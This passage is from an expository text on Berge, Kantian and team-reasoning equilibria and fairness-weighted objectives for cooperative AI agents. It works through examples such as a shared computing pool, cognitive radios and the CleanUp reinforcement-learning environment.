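NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular games may be much easier. The difficulty also arises without altruism. A Kantian equilibrium is an outcome that no player would want to change if everyone changed in the same way. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, proves a similar result for the mixed version, even in symmetric two-player games. Deciding whether some mixed strategy would give each player at least a specified payoff if both used it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP).

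### Equilibria in which everyone randomises

Sawicki and colleagues give an algorithm that finds every Berge equilibrium when each player has two actions. In one of their three-player games, player 1 takes its first action with probability p. Its expected payoffs against the four combinations of the others' actions are

4p + 3, 9 − 8p, 6 − 2p and 6p + 2.

If all three players randomise at a Berge equilibrium, these four payoffs must be equal, since otherwise the others could help player 1 by switching to the best combination. At p = 1/2, all four payoffs are 5. Similar equations for the other two players have solutions, so the game has an equilibrium of this kind. As with the coin tosses, though, player 1 gets 5 whatever the others do.

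Berge equilibria in which every player randomizes are rare with more than two players. In a ten-player game where everyone has two actions, each player's probability of choosing the first action would have to give that player the same expected payoff for all 512 combinations of the other players' actions.

Riedel and Torrente (2025), in *Berge Equilibria*, use algebraic geometry to express the conditions for a Berge equilibrium as a system of polynomial equations, which they analyse using Gröbner bases. A Gröbner basis is an equivalent system that is easier to solve, and computing one is somewhat like eliminating variables from linear equations. The paper's algorithms determine whether a given game has a Berge equilibrium and compute the equilibria if it does. Each game must be checked separately, and the problem remains computationally difficult. Gröbner bases can also become very large.

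Riedel and Torrente also prove an upper bound on the dimension of a determinantal variety, a set defined by requiring certain matrices to have low rank, and show that every game with an equilibrium in which everyone randomises lies within it. A game with three players and two actions each, which has 24 payoffs, shows why this is restrictive. For each player, four expressions must be equal, which gives three equations. One determines the player's probability, and the other two restrict the payoffs. The three players together impose six restrictions, leaving 18 of the 24 dimensions.

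A game with randomly drawn payoffs would almost never meet these restrictions. In the example from Sawicki and colleagues, raising one of player 1's payoffs from 7 to 7.1 destroys the equilibrium. Payoffs that represent an agent's benefit to its user are at best estimates, so a prediction that depends on exact equalities would be unreliable.

### Allowing a small shortfall

An approximate, or ε-Berge, equilibrium allows every player a shortfall of up to ε. Gaskó, Suciu and colleagues (2014), in *Characterization and Detection of ϵ-Berge Zhukovskii Equilibria*, define it by

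uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) − ε

for every player i and every combination of the others' actions.

In the game with payoffs such as s₁ + s₂ + s₃, three of the outcomes in the table qualify when ε is 1. Mixed strategies allow a smaller ε. If player 1 chooses 1, and players 2 and 3 each choose 1 with probability 2/3, all three shortfalls are 2/3. The shortfalls always add up to at least 2, so ε cannot be smaller than 2/3.

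Approximation is less useful when agents give away units. If n agents each give away one unit, at least one of them expects to receive no more than 1, although the others could give it n − 1, so ε must be at least n − 2. With ten agents, an approximate equilibrium must allow a shortfall of at least 8 when the highest possible payoff is 9.

A small tolerance makes more sense when an exact equilibrium exists but agents choose a little imprecisely. Gaskó and colleagues use a game in which each player has 10 units to keep or contribute, and every unit contributed adds 0.4 to each player's payoff. In the Berge equilibrium, everyone contributes all 10. In the two-player version with a tolerance of ε = 0.9, each player may hold back up to 2.25 units, because that lowers the other's payoff by at most 0.9.

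But a small ε does not guarantee a good outcome. With two players, each contributed unit returns 0.8 units in total, so both get 8 at the Berge equilibrium but would get 10 if neither contributed. With three players, full contribution gives each player 12, which is better for everyone than contributing nothing.

Gaskó and colleagues find approximate equilibria with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of 150 candidate outcomes and keeps the better ones. It compares two outcomes by counting how many players would gain if all the other players switched from one outcome to the other. The algorithm found good approximations in examples with two and three players. Unlike the algebraic method, it cannot prove that a game has no equilibrium.

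### Ranking the beneficiaries

Another way to resolve the conflict is to specify how much each player cares about each of the others. In a weighted altruistic game, every player assigns weights that add up to 1 to the other players' payoffs, and gives its own payoff no weight. Each player then chooses the action that maximises its weighted sum, given what everyone else does. For any fixed weights, this is an ordinary game with new payoffs, so if the game is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. However, as with unilateral support, the players may miss a chance to help someone by acting together.

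Suppose player 2 gives weight w to player 1 and 1 − w to player 3 in the game with payoffs such as s₁ + s₂ + s₃. Choosing 1 instead of 0 changes the weighted sum of their payoffs by w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1, so player 2 chooses 1 if it gives player 1 more weight and 0 if it gives player 3 more weight. Player 3 faces the same choice between players 1 and 2. Player 1 chooses 1 whatever its weights, since that helps both other players.

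| Player 2 favours | Player 3 favours | Payoffs to 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 | player 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| player 1 | player 2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| player 3 | player 1 | 2, 0, 2 |
| player 3 | player 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

Players 2 and 3 get no more by favouring each other than by both favouring player 1. Each gives up 1 of its own payoff to spare the other a loss of 1, and player 1 loses 2 as a result.

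In this game the outcome depends only on whom each player favours, not on the exact weights. A developer might therefore need to specify only that one team's jobs matter more than another's. If the weights are equal, players 2 and 3 are indifferent between their actions, and all four outcomes in the table are equilibria. Similarly, when three impartial agents each give away one unit, agents 1 and 2 may both give to agent 3 while agent 3 gives to agent 1, leaving agent 2 with nothing.

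An outcome is a unilateral support equilibrium if and only if it is an equilibrium for every choice of weights. Every Berge equilibrium is a unilateral support equilibrium, so it remains an equilibrium whatever weights the players give one another. When a game has no unilateral support equilibrium, two equally altruistic groups of agents can behave differently because they favour different beneficiaries.

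## Serving others, serving the group and following a universal rule

A player in a weighted altruistic game ignores its own payoff, but someone who asks for "cooperative" AI agents may want something else. A cooperative agent might consider its own user's interests along with those of other agents' users, or it might act as it would want every agent to act. All three kinds of agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so they are easy to confuse, but they act differently in many other games.

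### Three objectives

| Agent | What agent i maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-interested | uᵢ(s), its own payoff |
| Altruistic | the sum of uⱼ(s) over every player except i |
| Collective-payoff | the sum of uⱼ(s) over every player, including i |
| Kantian | uᵢ(x, x, …, x), its own payoff if everyone chose action x |

As Colman and colleagues explain, psychologists describe such differences as "social value orientations", rules that turn a game's payoffs into what a player actually tries to maximise. With two players, the altruistic orientation leads exactly to Berge equilibrium. With more players, adding up the others' payoffs is only one way to weigh them against each other.

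The Kantian agent is named after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a rule one could want everybody to follow. The agent cares only about its own payoff, but it doesn't take the others' actions as given. Istrate gives a general definition for players who start from different actions. They may all switch to the same action, add the same amount to their actions or multiply them by the same factor, and each version has its own equilibria.

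An invented example shows how the objectives differ. Two agents share a dataset that contains errors, and each can spend 0, 1 or 2 hours cleaning it. Totals of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours are worth 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 to each user, respectively. Each hour an agent works reduces its own user's payoff by 3.

| | B cleans 0 hours | B cleans 1 hour | B cleans 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cleans 0 hours** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 6, 0 |
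| **A cleans 1 hour** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **A cleans 2 hours** | 0, 6 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The next table gives the number of hours A should clean under each objective.

| What A expects of B | Self-interested | Altruistic | Collective-payoff | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If A expects B to clean for 2 hours, A cleans for 2 hours as an altruist, 0 as a collective-payoff agent and 1 as a Kantian. Two altruists each clean for 2 hours and get 2 each, while two Kantian agents each clean for 1 hour and get 3 each. The altruists do worse because a third hour of cleaning brings the two users a combined benefit of only 2, less than the 3 it takes in effort. Collective-payoff agents want exactly 2 hours of cleaning in total, but they have to agree on who does them. If each expects the other to do both hours, nobody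 cleans and both get 0.

The collective-payoff agent's choice has to depend on B here. If some action in a symmetric two-player game gives the highest total whatever the other player does, a Kantian agent would be content with it too. This is because, if both players start with the same action, switching first one and then the other to the total-maximizing action never lowers the total.

Roemer (2018), the economist who developed Kantian equilibrium, shows that it is efficient in games where each player always gains, or always loses, when the others do more. The cleaning game is of this kind. If an unequal outcome were better than the Kantian one for some player and worse for nobody, the player doing the most work in it would gain further if the others did as much. That player would then prefer this common level to the Kantian one, which is impossible because the Kantian level was chosen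 as the best common level. Roemer concludes that cooperation doesn't require altruism, because people with ordinary preferences can cooperate through Kantian reasoning.

Critics cited by Istrate call this magical thinking, since choosing an action does not make others choose it. The criticism is weaker for copies of one model with the same prompt, which are likely to reason alike. But acting alike can itself cause failure, as in Platonia's dilemma, which Istrate takes from Douglas Hofstadter. Each of 20 players may submit their name for a prize, and a player wins only if nobody else submits. If all players must follow the same rule, the best one is to submit with probability 1/20. Exactly one player then submits only about 38% of the time, whereas a group that could appoint one member to submit would always win.

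### Whether a shared reward makes agents altruistic

It is tempting to use Berge equilibrium to describe AI agents that developers have trained for collective benefit. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers reward every agent for the total benefit to all users.
2. The agents continue to pursue that total when people use them.
3. An agent that pursues the total benefit is acting for the others.
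4. When every agent acts for the others, the outcome is a Berge equilibrium.

Developers can choose such a reward, but the agents may learn a different goal from it, as explained earlier. Even if they learn the intended goal, pursuing the total payoff is not the same as acting for the others. However, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) note in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* that research on learning agents usually represents altruism as maximising a sum of all agents' payoffs.

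Suppose an agent can give another agent a benefit b by giving up c of its own payoff. An altruist does so whenever b is positive, but a collective-payoff agent does so only when b is greater than c. Colman and colleagues use the same two quantities to build a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which b must exceed c. Both kinds of agent therefore cooperate in that game, so cooperation does not show which objective an agent has. A more informative test would let an agent help another user a little at a large loss to its own user.

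Leaving out an agent's own payoff can change its choice even in a group of a hundred, where that payoff is only a hundredth of the total, because the choice depends on how much the action changes each payoff. If an action lowers the agent's payoff by 10 and raises the combined payoff of all the others by 1, an altruist takes it and a collective-payoff agent does not, however large the group.

Haller describes a couple who own a single ticket to a sold-out concert. If both go out, they have dinner together and get a payoff of 4 each. If both stay home, they get 3 each. If only one goes out, that person attends the concert and gets 8, while the other gets 2. Two altruists each stay home so that the other can go, and the ticket goes unused. Two selfish people both go out, which also leaves the ticket unused but gives them 4 each. A couple who wanted the highest total would send one person to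 the concert, for a total of 10.

In some of the earlier three-player games, altruism also does not lead to a Berge equilibrium, either because agents that help separately miss a useful change they would have to make together, or because no Berge equilibrium exists.

The argument is appealing partly because it shifts between two meanings of "payoff". If the payoff is the shared reward, the agents are playing a common-payoff game, in which the best outcomes are always Berge equilibria. In the cleaning game, this makes every outcome with 2 hours in total a Berge equilibrium. But if the payoff is the benefit to each agent's own user, the only Berge equilibrium is for each agent to clean for 2 hours. The two sets of equilibria do not overlap. To get two agents to play the second kind, a developer would have to reward each one only for the benefit to the other's user.

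### Where Berge and Kantian equilibria coincide

Ünveren, Donduran and Barokas (2023), in *On self- and other-regarding cooperation*, compared Berge equilibrium with Kantian equilibrium. They found that in symmetric games, every efficient Berge equilibrium is generically also Kantian, meaning that exceptions occur only when payoffs happen to satisfy exact equalities. In asymmetric games, the two concepts generically differ.

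Efficiency alone explains the agreement when both players act alike. If another common action gave both players a higher payoff, the original outcome would not be efficient. An efficient outcome of this kind is therefore Kantian, whatever reasoning led the players to it. The Berge equilibrium of the cleaning game is inefficient and not Kantian.

Haller gives more detail on these results, which cover two-player games and use the version of Kantian equilibrium in which players multiply their actions by the same factor. In any such game, symmetric or not, an efficient outcome that is both a Berge and a Nash equilibrium is also Kantian. In generic games, however, no outcome in which both players put positive probability on all their actions is both Berge and Kantian. Multiplying probabilities is also a problem because they must still add up to 1. Players therefore cannot rescale all of them freely,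 and the action listed last is treated differently from the others. As a result, relabeling the actions can make any pure outcome a Kantian equilibrium.

Haller's further result that fully mixed Berge and Nash equilibria coincide in every two-player game cannot be right as stated. Suppose two agents get nothing unless they choose the same server. On the first server, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 1, and on the second these payoffs are swapped. Agent 1 then chooses the first server with probability 2/3 in the fully mixed Nash equilibrium and 1/3 in the fully mixed Berge equilibrium.

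When actions vary continuously, the definitions imply that Berge and Kantian equilibria rarely coincide where both players could do slightly more or slightly less. At such a Berge equilibrium, a small change in one player's action has almost no effect on the other's payoff. At such a Kantian equilibrium, a small proportional change by both players has almost no effect on either payoff. An outcome can be both only if a small change in each player's action also has almost no effect on that player's own payoff. For two players, that makes four conditions on two actions, which only exceptional games satisfy.

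The same calculation shows that such a Berge equilibrium is almost never efficient. Each player could move slightly in its own favour while barely reducing the other's payoff, and if both did so, both would gain. Efficient Berge equilibria therefore tend to lie at the limits of what players can do, such as contributing everything they have.

An application by Crettez and Musy, which Haller summarises, shows how far the concepts can diverge in an asymmetric game. Several countries each choose a legal standard, and each wants its standard to be close to both its own ideal and the other countries' standards. In a Berge equilibrium, the others help a country most by copying its standard, so all countries end up with the same one. In the Kantian version where everyone shifts by the same amount, the distances between standards don't change, so each country considers only its own ideal and no common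 standard emerges. But there is a continuum of Berge equilibria, and the definition provides no way to choose among them. If payoffs are concave, every country adopts a single country's ideal in the efficient equilibria. AI agents that need a common data format but prefer different ones are in a similar position.

"Acting alike" often has no clear meaning when players differ. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) treats actions as alike if together they divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally. It measures these gains relative to the uncooperative outcome, so every player does better than at the Nash equilibrium.

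Players can also choose a rule before they know which role they will have. Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, proves that players who universalise at that stage behave like altruists in the original game. Unlike the altruists in Berge equilibrium, these altruists also count their own payoffs. If everyone follows the same plan and a fair draw assigns the roles, a player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs to all the roles. A player who universalises fully therefore wants the same outcome as a collective-payoff agent.

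### Team reasoning

An altruist still asks what it should do, given what others will do. In team reasoning, each player instead asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and plays its part. Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, argues that no change to the players' payoffs can reproduce this reasoning. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* calls a similar position the "incompatibility claim" and points out that theories of altered payoffs cannot explain some of the coordination people achieve if the claim is true.

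The usual example is the Hi-Lo game, where altruism gives the players no extra reason to aim for the outcome that both prefer. A team reasoner compares the combinations of actions directly and plays its part in the better one. A Kantian agent also plays its part in that combination. Istrate finds that Kantian equilibria are always team-reasoning equilibria, but not the other way round.

Theories of team reasoning define the group's goal differently. Michael Bacharach represented it by a single team utility, which might be the sum of the payoffs. Sugden objects that such a team may ask some members to accept losses so that others gain more. In his Trust Game, player A can hold, which leaves both players with 0, or send. If A sends, player B can keep everything, which leaves A with −1 and B with 5, or return a share, which leaves each with 2. The total is 4 either way, so maximising it gives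 B no reason to return anything. Sugden's players look for mutual benefit, and only the equal split leaves both better off than if A had held.

Bacharach's team reasoners cooperate even when they are almost sure that the other player will not. Sugden's team reasoners cooperate only if they have enough assurance that the others will do their part, which makes them harder to exploit than an unconditional altruist.

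Sugden defines a "mutually beneficial practice" by two conditions. Every player must get more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did, and every subgroup must benefit from the participation of the remaining players. His example of three drivers stuck in a snowdrift shows why the second condition is needed. Clearing the snow is worth 4 to each driver, and those who dig share a cost of 6. If all three dig, they get 2 each. If only two dig, the diggers get 1 each and the third driver gets 4. All three then get more than the 0 they could guarantee themselves, which meets the first condition. But the diggers gain nothing from the third driver's participation, so this is not a mutually beneficial practice.

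Crettez (2017), in *On Sugden's "mutually beneficial practice" and Berge equilibrium*, connects this idea with Berge equilibrium. The definitions alone show that neither concept implies the other. In the cleaning game, cleaning for one hour each is a mutually beneficial practice, because both agents get 3 and neither could guarantee more than 1. But it is not a Berge equilibrium, because either agent could raise the other's payoff to 4 by cleaning for another hour.

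Conversely, suppose the third driver has no shovel. The other two do the best they can for everyone by digging, so the outcome is a Berge equilibrium, but it is not a mutually beneficial practice because the third driver contributes nothing. With only two players, a Berge equilibrium is a mutually beneficial practice whenever each gets more than they could guarantee themselves. This is slightly stricter than Vaisman's condition, which also allows them to get exactly that amount.

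### Building fairness into learning agents

A developer can build a cooperative objective into the reward that an agent learns from. The simplest choice is the sum of all payoffs, but a sum takes no account of who gets what. Xu and colleagues propose a "fair altruistic utility" instead, in which agent i maximises

log uᵢ + α × (the sum of log uⱼ over all other agents j).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about others. Taking logarithms of payoffs makes equal percentage gains count equally, so raising a payoff from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising one from 10 to 20. When α is 1, every agent maximises the product of all payoffs. If two agents divide 10 units, for example, the sum is always 10, but the product is 25 for an equal split and 9 for a split of 9 and 1. Maximising the product is known as "proportional fairness", a standard engineers first used to share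 capacity in telecommunications networks.

An agent of this kind never gives another agent's log payoff more weight than its own. As α rises, it shifts from pursuing its own payoff to pursuing a fairer version of the collective payoff. It never becomes the altruist of Berge equilibrium, which gives its own payoff no weight.

Xu and colleagues calculate how large α must be for mutual cooperation to become a Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, T the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff from cooperating with a defector. The condition is

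α ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S).

Logarithms require positive payoffs, so the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3 and S = 0, needs a constant added to every payoff. Adding 1 gives a threshold of about 0.29 and adding 2 gives about 0.37, so the threshold depends on where the payoff scale starts, which is often arbitrary. With ordinary payoffs instead of logarithms, the threshold would be 2/3 whatever the constant. Reaching the threshold does not guarantee cooperation, because with 1 added, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until α reaches about 0.63.

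Xu and colleagues apply the idea to games that unfold over time by replacing each payoff with the total reward an agent can expect, giving later rewards less weight. During training, they divide an action's effect on each agent by that agent's expected total. An extra apple therefore counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 5 as for one that expects 50.

They tested this in CleanUp, a simulated world in which seven agents earn rewards by harvesting apples. The apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, and an agent cannot harvest while it is cleaning the river. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only its surroundings.

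With α at 1, agents trained on the fair objective collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven collected similar numbers. Agents trained on the plain sum levelled off near 40. Only two of them learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and, with seven agents, ranges from 0, when everyone gets the same, to about 0.86. Theirs was near 0.8.

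This is evidence against training on a summed reward with these algorithms, but not against maximising the total as a goal. The agents that collected 40 apples were far from maximising the total, since 120 were possible. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on a summed reward is rewarded for others' harvests whatever it does, so it has trouble learning which of its actions help.

A similar problem may explain why more concern for others did not always improve results. With the main algorithm, agents with α at 0.7 collected the most apples, and those at 0.2 did less well because they coordinated less on cleaning. Fully cooperative agents, with α at 1, had the smallest and most unequal harvest, although the Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every setting. A second algorithm did best at 0.5, but its training was too unstable to support firm conclusions.

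Xu and colleagues do not prove that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and they report on only one environment, CleanUp. Seven agents also put little pressure on the supply of apples, so the experiment does not show how the fair objective would perform when apples are scarce.

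## What altruistic agents do with a shared resource

Pykacz and colleagues write that when every player tries to maximise the others' payoffs, "everyone is better off", and that Berge equilibria therefore generally give higher payoffs than Nash equilibria. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the pool of computing time it depends on the smallest request an agent is allowed to make.

### How the smallest request decides the outcome

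The solution below follows from the definition of a Berge equilibrium and does not come from a published source. As before, each of three agents earns x(12 − X), where x is its request and X is the total of all requests. Self-interested agents request 3 each and earn 9 each.

If one agent requests x and the other two request a combined t, the first agent earns x(12 − x − t). For any fixed positive x, this falls as t rises, so the others help the first agent most by requesting as little as the rules permit. If x is zero, the first agent earns nothing whatever the others request.

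Suppose the rules set a minimum request m above zero. Every agent then requests a positive amount, so each does best when the other two request m. The only Berge equilibrium is for all three to request m, which earns each of them m(12 − 3m). If the minimum is zero, an agent that requests a positive amount does best when the other two request nothing, so at most one agent can use the pool in a Berge equilibrium.

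| Permitted requests (whole units) | Berge equilibria | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | all request 2 | 12 each |
| 1 to 3 | all request 1 | 9 each |
| 0 to 3 | nobody requests anything | 0 each |
| 0 to 3 | one agent requests 1, 2 or 3 and the others nothing | 11, 20 or 27 for the user, 0 for the others |

With requests of 1 to 3, altruists do no better than selfish agents. Selfish agents take too much (9 units worth 3 each), and altruists take too little (3 units worth 9 each). The formula m(12 − 3m) exceeds 9 only when m is between 1 and 3, and it peaks at 2. So altruists earn 12 in the first game only because the smallest permitted request is the efficient one, and they would request less if they could. Kantian agents would request 2 under all three sets of rules and earn 12 each.

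The altruists hold back too much because they ignore how their restraint hurts their own users. The table gives the effects per unit cut when all three agents request the same amount and one of them then makes a small cut.

| Current request of each agent | Combined gain to the other two | Cost to the agent's own user |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |

When an agent cuts its use of the resource from 3 to 2, the others gain much more than it loses. Below 2, the agent loses more from each cut than the others gain, but an altruistic agent keeps cutting as long as the others gain anything.

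When agents may request nothing, the idle pool is a Berge equilibrium because an agent that requests nothing cannot benefit from the others' restraint. Nobody can help it, so the others already give it the best possible support, which is all the definition requires. All three would earn 12 if they requested 2 each, so the idle pool is not even weakly Pareto efficient.

The total payoff can be much higher when only one agent uses the pool. If the rules allow larger requests, a lone agent that takes 6 units earns 36, the most the pool can yield. But an altruist has no reason to choose 6 over 1 or 11, because the amount doesn't affect agents that request nothing. A secondary instruction to serve its own user when nobody else is affected would settle the amount, but not which agent should use the pool. Istrate notes a similar weakness in the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to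 attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If each defers to the other's taste, they end up at different concerts.

Vaisman's condition excludes equilibria that give a player less than it could guarantee itself, which removes all the outcomes in the last two rows of the first table. With requests capped at 3, an agent can guarantee itself at least 9 by requesting 3, while the idle agents get 0, so the game has no Berge–Vaisman equilibrium. Without a cap, the others could overwhelm the pool with requests, so an agent can guarantee itself only 0 and leaving the pool idle satisfies the condition.

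A small minimum request does less harm in a larger group. With n agents, requesting the minimum gives better results than selfish play whenever the minimum is between 1/n of the selfish request and the full selfish request. For ten agents, that range is about 0.11 to 1.09 units. Selfish play wastes so much in a large group that even altruists who request very little do better, provided each must take something.

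### Agents that want the highest total

A collective-payoff agent includes its own user's payoff in the total, so it does not defer without limit. The total payoff is highest when the requests add up to 6, so an agent that expects the others to request t in total requests 6 − t. Any division of 6 units is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the total payoff by changing its own request.

Agreeing on a division is harder. If each agent can request 0 to 3 whole units, there are ten equally good ways to divide the 6 units, and each agent may have a different one in mind.

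| | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Agent 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division that agent 1 follows | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Division that agent 2 follows | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Division that agent 3 follows | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each row adds up to 6, so every agent is following an optimal plan. But each takes the 3 units that its own plan assigns to it, so they request 9 in total and each earns 9, the same as if all three were selfish. If the rules allow requests of 4, each agent might follow a split of 4, 1 and 1 with the 4 for itself. They would then request 12 units in total and earn nothing. They can also request too little. If each agent follows a plan that gives it only 1 unit, they request 3 in total and again earn 9 each.

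Maximising the sum of payoffs does not favour an equal split, even though that is the obvious choice when the agents are alike. A concern for fairness can favour it. Suppose each agent maximises the product of the three payoffs, as in the fair objective of Xu and colleagues with full weight on others. Its best request is then (12 − t)/4, where t is the total requested by the other two. In the only equilibrium where everyone earns something, each agent requests 2 units. The agents need no agreement about who gets what, although they still have to predict one another's requests.

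Small differences between agents can also help them spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine language-model agents chose between two servers, one that could finish six jobs and one that could finish two. When they had identical information, all the agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol chose the larger server, so six jobs finished. When each agent also saw a different number, with no instructions for using it, the average rose to 7.25 finished jobs. Each agent was trying to finish its own job, but agents with a common goal would also need a difference of this kind if their best plan gives them unequal shares.

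### Two radios and 24 channels

In *Emergence of Techno-social Norms in Cognitive Radio Environments*, Cremene and Dumitrescu (2012) applied Berge equilibrium to a resource of almost the same form, unlicensed radio spectrum. They studied cognitive radios, which sense which channels are free and retune themselves to use them. They looked for rules of behaviour that manufacturers could build into these radios so that the spectrum would need less outside regulation.

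In the main model, two radios choose at the same time how many of 24 channels to use. The more channels are in use, the more interference there is and the less data each channel carries. A radio that uses c channels earns

c(24 − C) − 3c,

where C is the total number in use and 3 is the cost of running one channel. This equals c(21 − C), so the model is the pool game with two agents and 21 in place of 12.

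| Outcome | Channels used | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 7 and 7 | 49 and 49 |
| Fair optimum | 5.25 and 5.25 | 55.13 and 55.13 |
| Berge equilibrium | one radio transmits, the other is idle | up to 110.25 for one, 0 for the other |

If the radios can use only whole channels, 6 channels for one and 8 for the other is also a Nash equilibrium, with payoffs of 42 and 56, and the fair optimum becomes 5 channels and a payoff of 55 for each radio. Cremene and Dumitrescu suggest this fair outcome as the rule for improving on the Nash equilibrium. They treat the Berge outcome as a borderline case that might describe unreliable or unstable channels, but the payoff formula is enough to explain it. Any channel that one radio uses makes the other's channels worse, so a radio that maximizes only the other's payoff uses none.

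With two radios, selfishness does little damage. The Nash total is 98, about 11% below the maximum of 110.25. Altruism could do much more damage, even if each radio had to request a minimum number of channels. With a minimum of one, two altruistic radios would use one channel each and earn 19 each, for a total of 38.

Taking turns would make the one-sided outcome fair. Two radios that alternate, each using 10.5 channels while the other is silent, average 55.13 each, the same as at the fair optimum. In the pool game, three agents that take turns using 6 units average 12 each. But altruism alone does not determine whose turn it is. Cremene and Dumitrescu point out that users of unlicensed spectrum are anonymous and may never meet again, which makes it hard for them to develop a custom of taking turns.

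The study simulates a single simultaneous choice and assumes that radios sense the channels perfectly. It used an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 100 candidate outcomes to find the equilibria. In the Berge equilibria it reported, the active radio uses between 0 and 10 channels, but the definition allows any number, because no other choice by the silent radio would give the active radio a better result. The study reports no Berge equilibrium for its second model, in which radios choose how much data to send per channel. The results therefore illustrate what the concept implies for shared spectrum but are not evidence of how real radios would behave.

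The radio model is adapted from Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Haller discusses the version with two identical firms as a case where altruism would be beneficial but is unlikely, since firms do not give up profits to help their rivals. Both firms would gain by producing less than at the Nash equilibrium. But if both were fully altruistic, at least one would produce nothing, which is less than the level that is best for both.

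### Haller's comparisons of welfare

Haller examines whether Berge equilibria leave players better off across a range of games and calls the findings "mixed". In the earlier example of the couple with one concert ticket, two altruists get 3 each and two selfish partners get 4 each. He adds a third couple, a selfish Jake and an altruistic Jane. Jake goes to the concert, Jane stays at home, and both get 8.

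Haller's figure of 8 for Jane measures her satisfaction, which depends only on how Jake fares. Judged by her own evening, she gets 2, like anyone who stays home alone. The second figure matters more for AI agents, because an agent's user does not gain when the agent achieves an altruistic goal. Jane and Jake still have the highest total, with 10 compared with 8 for the selfish couple and 6 for the altruistic couple. Similarly, two altruists would leave the pool to a single selfish agent, which would request 6 units if the rules allowed and earn the full 36.

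Haller considers whether altruism helps players reach the better of two Nash equilibria in a stag hunt. Both players get 9 if they hunt the stag and 7 if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Only the stag outcome is a Berge equilibrium, as Colman and colleagues found, because when both hunt hares, either player could raise the other's payoff from 7 to 8 by switching to the stag. Haller writes that both Nash equilibria are also Berge equilibria, so that altruism does not select the better one, but his own payoffs contradict this.

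Haller's conclusion does hold for his other game, a version of Hi-Lo. It would also hold in the stag hunt if players maximised the sum of their payoffs. Colman and colleagues calculate total payoffs of 18 when both players hunt stag, 14 when both hunt hares and 8 when they choose differently, so a player who expects the other to hunt hares maximises the total by hunting hares too. Altruists do better than collective-payoff agents in this game because they ignore the risk of ending up with 0.

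Altruism can also select the worst equilibrium. Haller starts from the three-player game with payoffs such as s₁ + s₂ + s₃, which has no Berge equilibrium, and gives each player a third action, 2. If all three choose 2, each gets 1/2. If only some of them do, everyone gets −2. The enlarged game has two Nash equilibria:

- All choose 1, for payoffs of 3, 1 and 1. This is not a Berge equilibrium, because players 2 and 3 could still help each other by switching to 0.
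- All choose 2, for payoffs of 1/2 each. This is the only Berge equilibrium, because any change by the others brings the remaining player down to −2.

The second outcome passes the test only because the players have no way left to help, and all three are worse off there.

In another of Haller's games, altruism keeps the good equilibrium but adds a bad one. Each of three players chooses 0 or 1. Player 1 receives its own number, and each of the others receives the smaller of its own number and player 1's. The only Nash equilibrium is for all three to choose 1, which gives each of them 1. This is also a Berge equilibrium, but so is everyone choosing 0, which gives each of them 0, because a player who has chosen 0 gets 0 whatever the others do. The same is true of an agent that requests nothing from the pool.

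Even where altruism improves on self-interest, agents may still do much worse than they could. In a two-player game given by Haller, each player gets a payoff of 3 at the Nash equilibrium and 4 at the Berge equilibrium, while another outcome would give them 8 and 6.

### When altruism helps a shared resource

The pool and Haller's games suggest that altruism helps when each step an agent takes for the others, up to the limit of what it can do, benefits them more than it harms the agent's own user. This condition holds when agents must choose between requests of 2 and 3. It also holds in the contribution game studied by Gaskó and colleagues when there are three players, but not when there are two. If further steps stop producing a net benefit before the limit, altruists sacrifice too much. A guaranteed minimum allocation can prevent this, but only if it is close to the efficient share.

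Where agents can defer completely, the damage depends on how much one user can do with the resource. In the pool, a lone agent can earn the full 36, but if its user has only 3 units of work, it earns 27, no more than three selfish agents earn in total. Experiments with learning agents show that a single user need not be wasteful. In *Commons Harvest*, a simulated orchard, apples grow back faster where other apples remain, so greedy picking destroys the supply. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that trained agents performed best there when only one was present, although in principle several should have been able to do as well. But even when one user uses the resource efficiently, the other users in the group get nothing.

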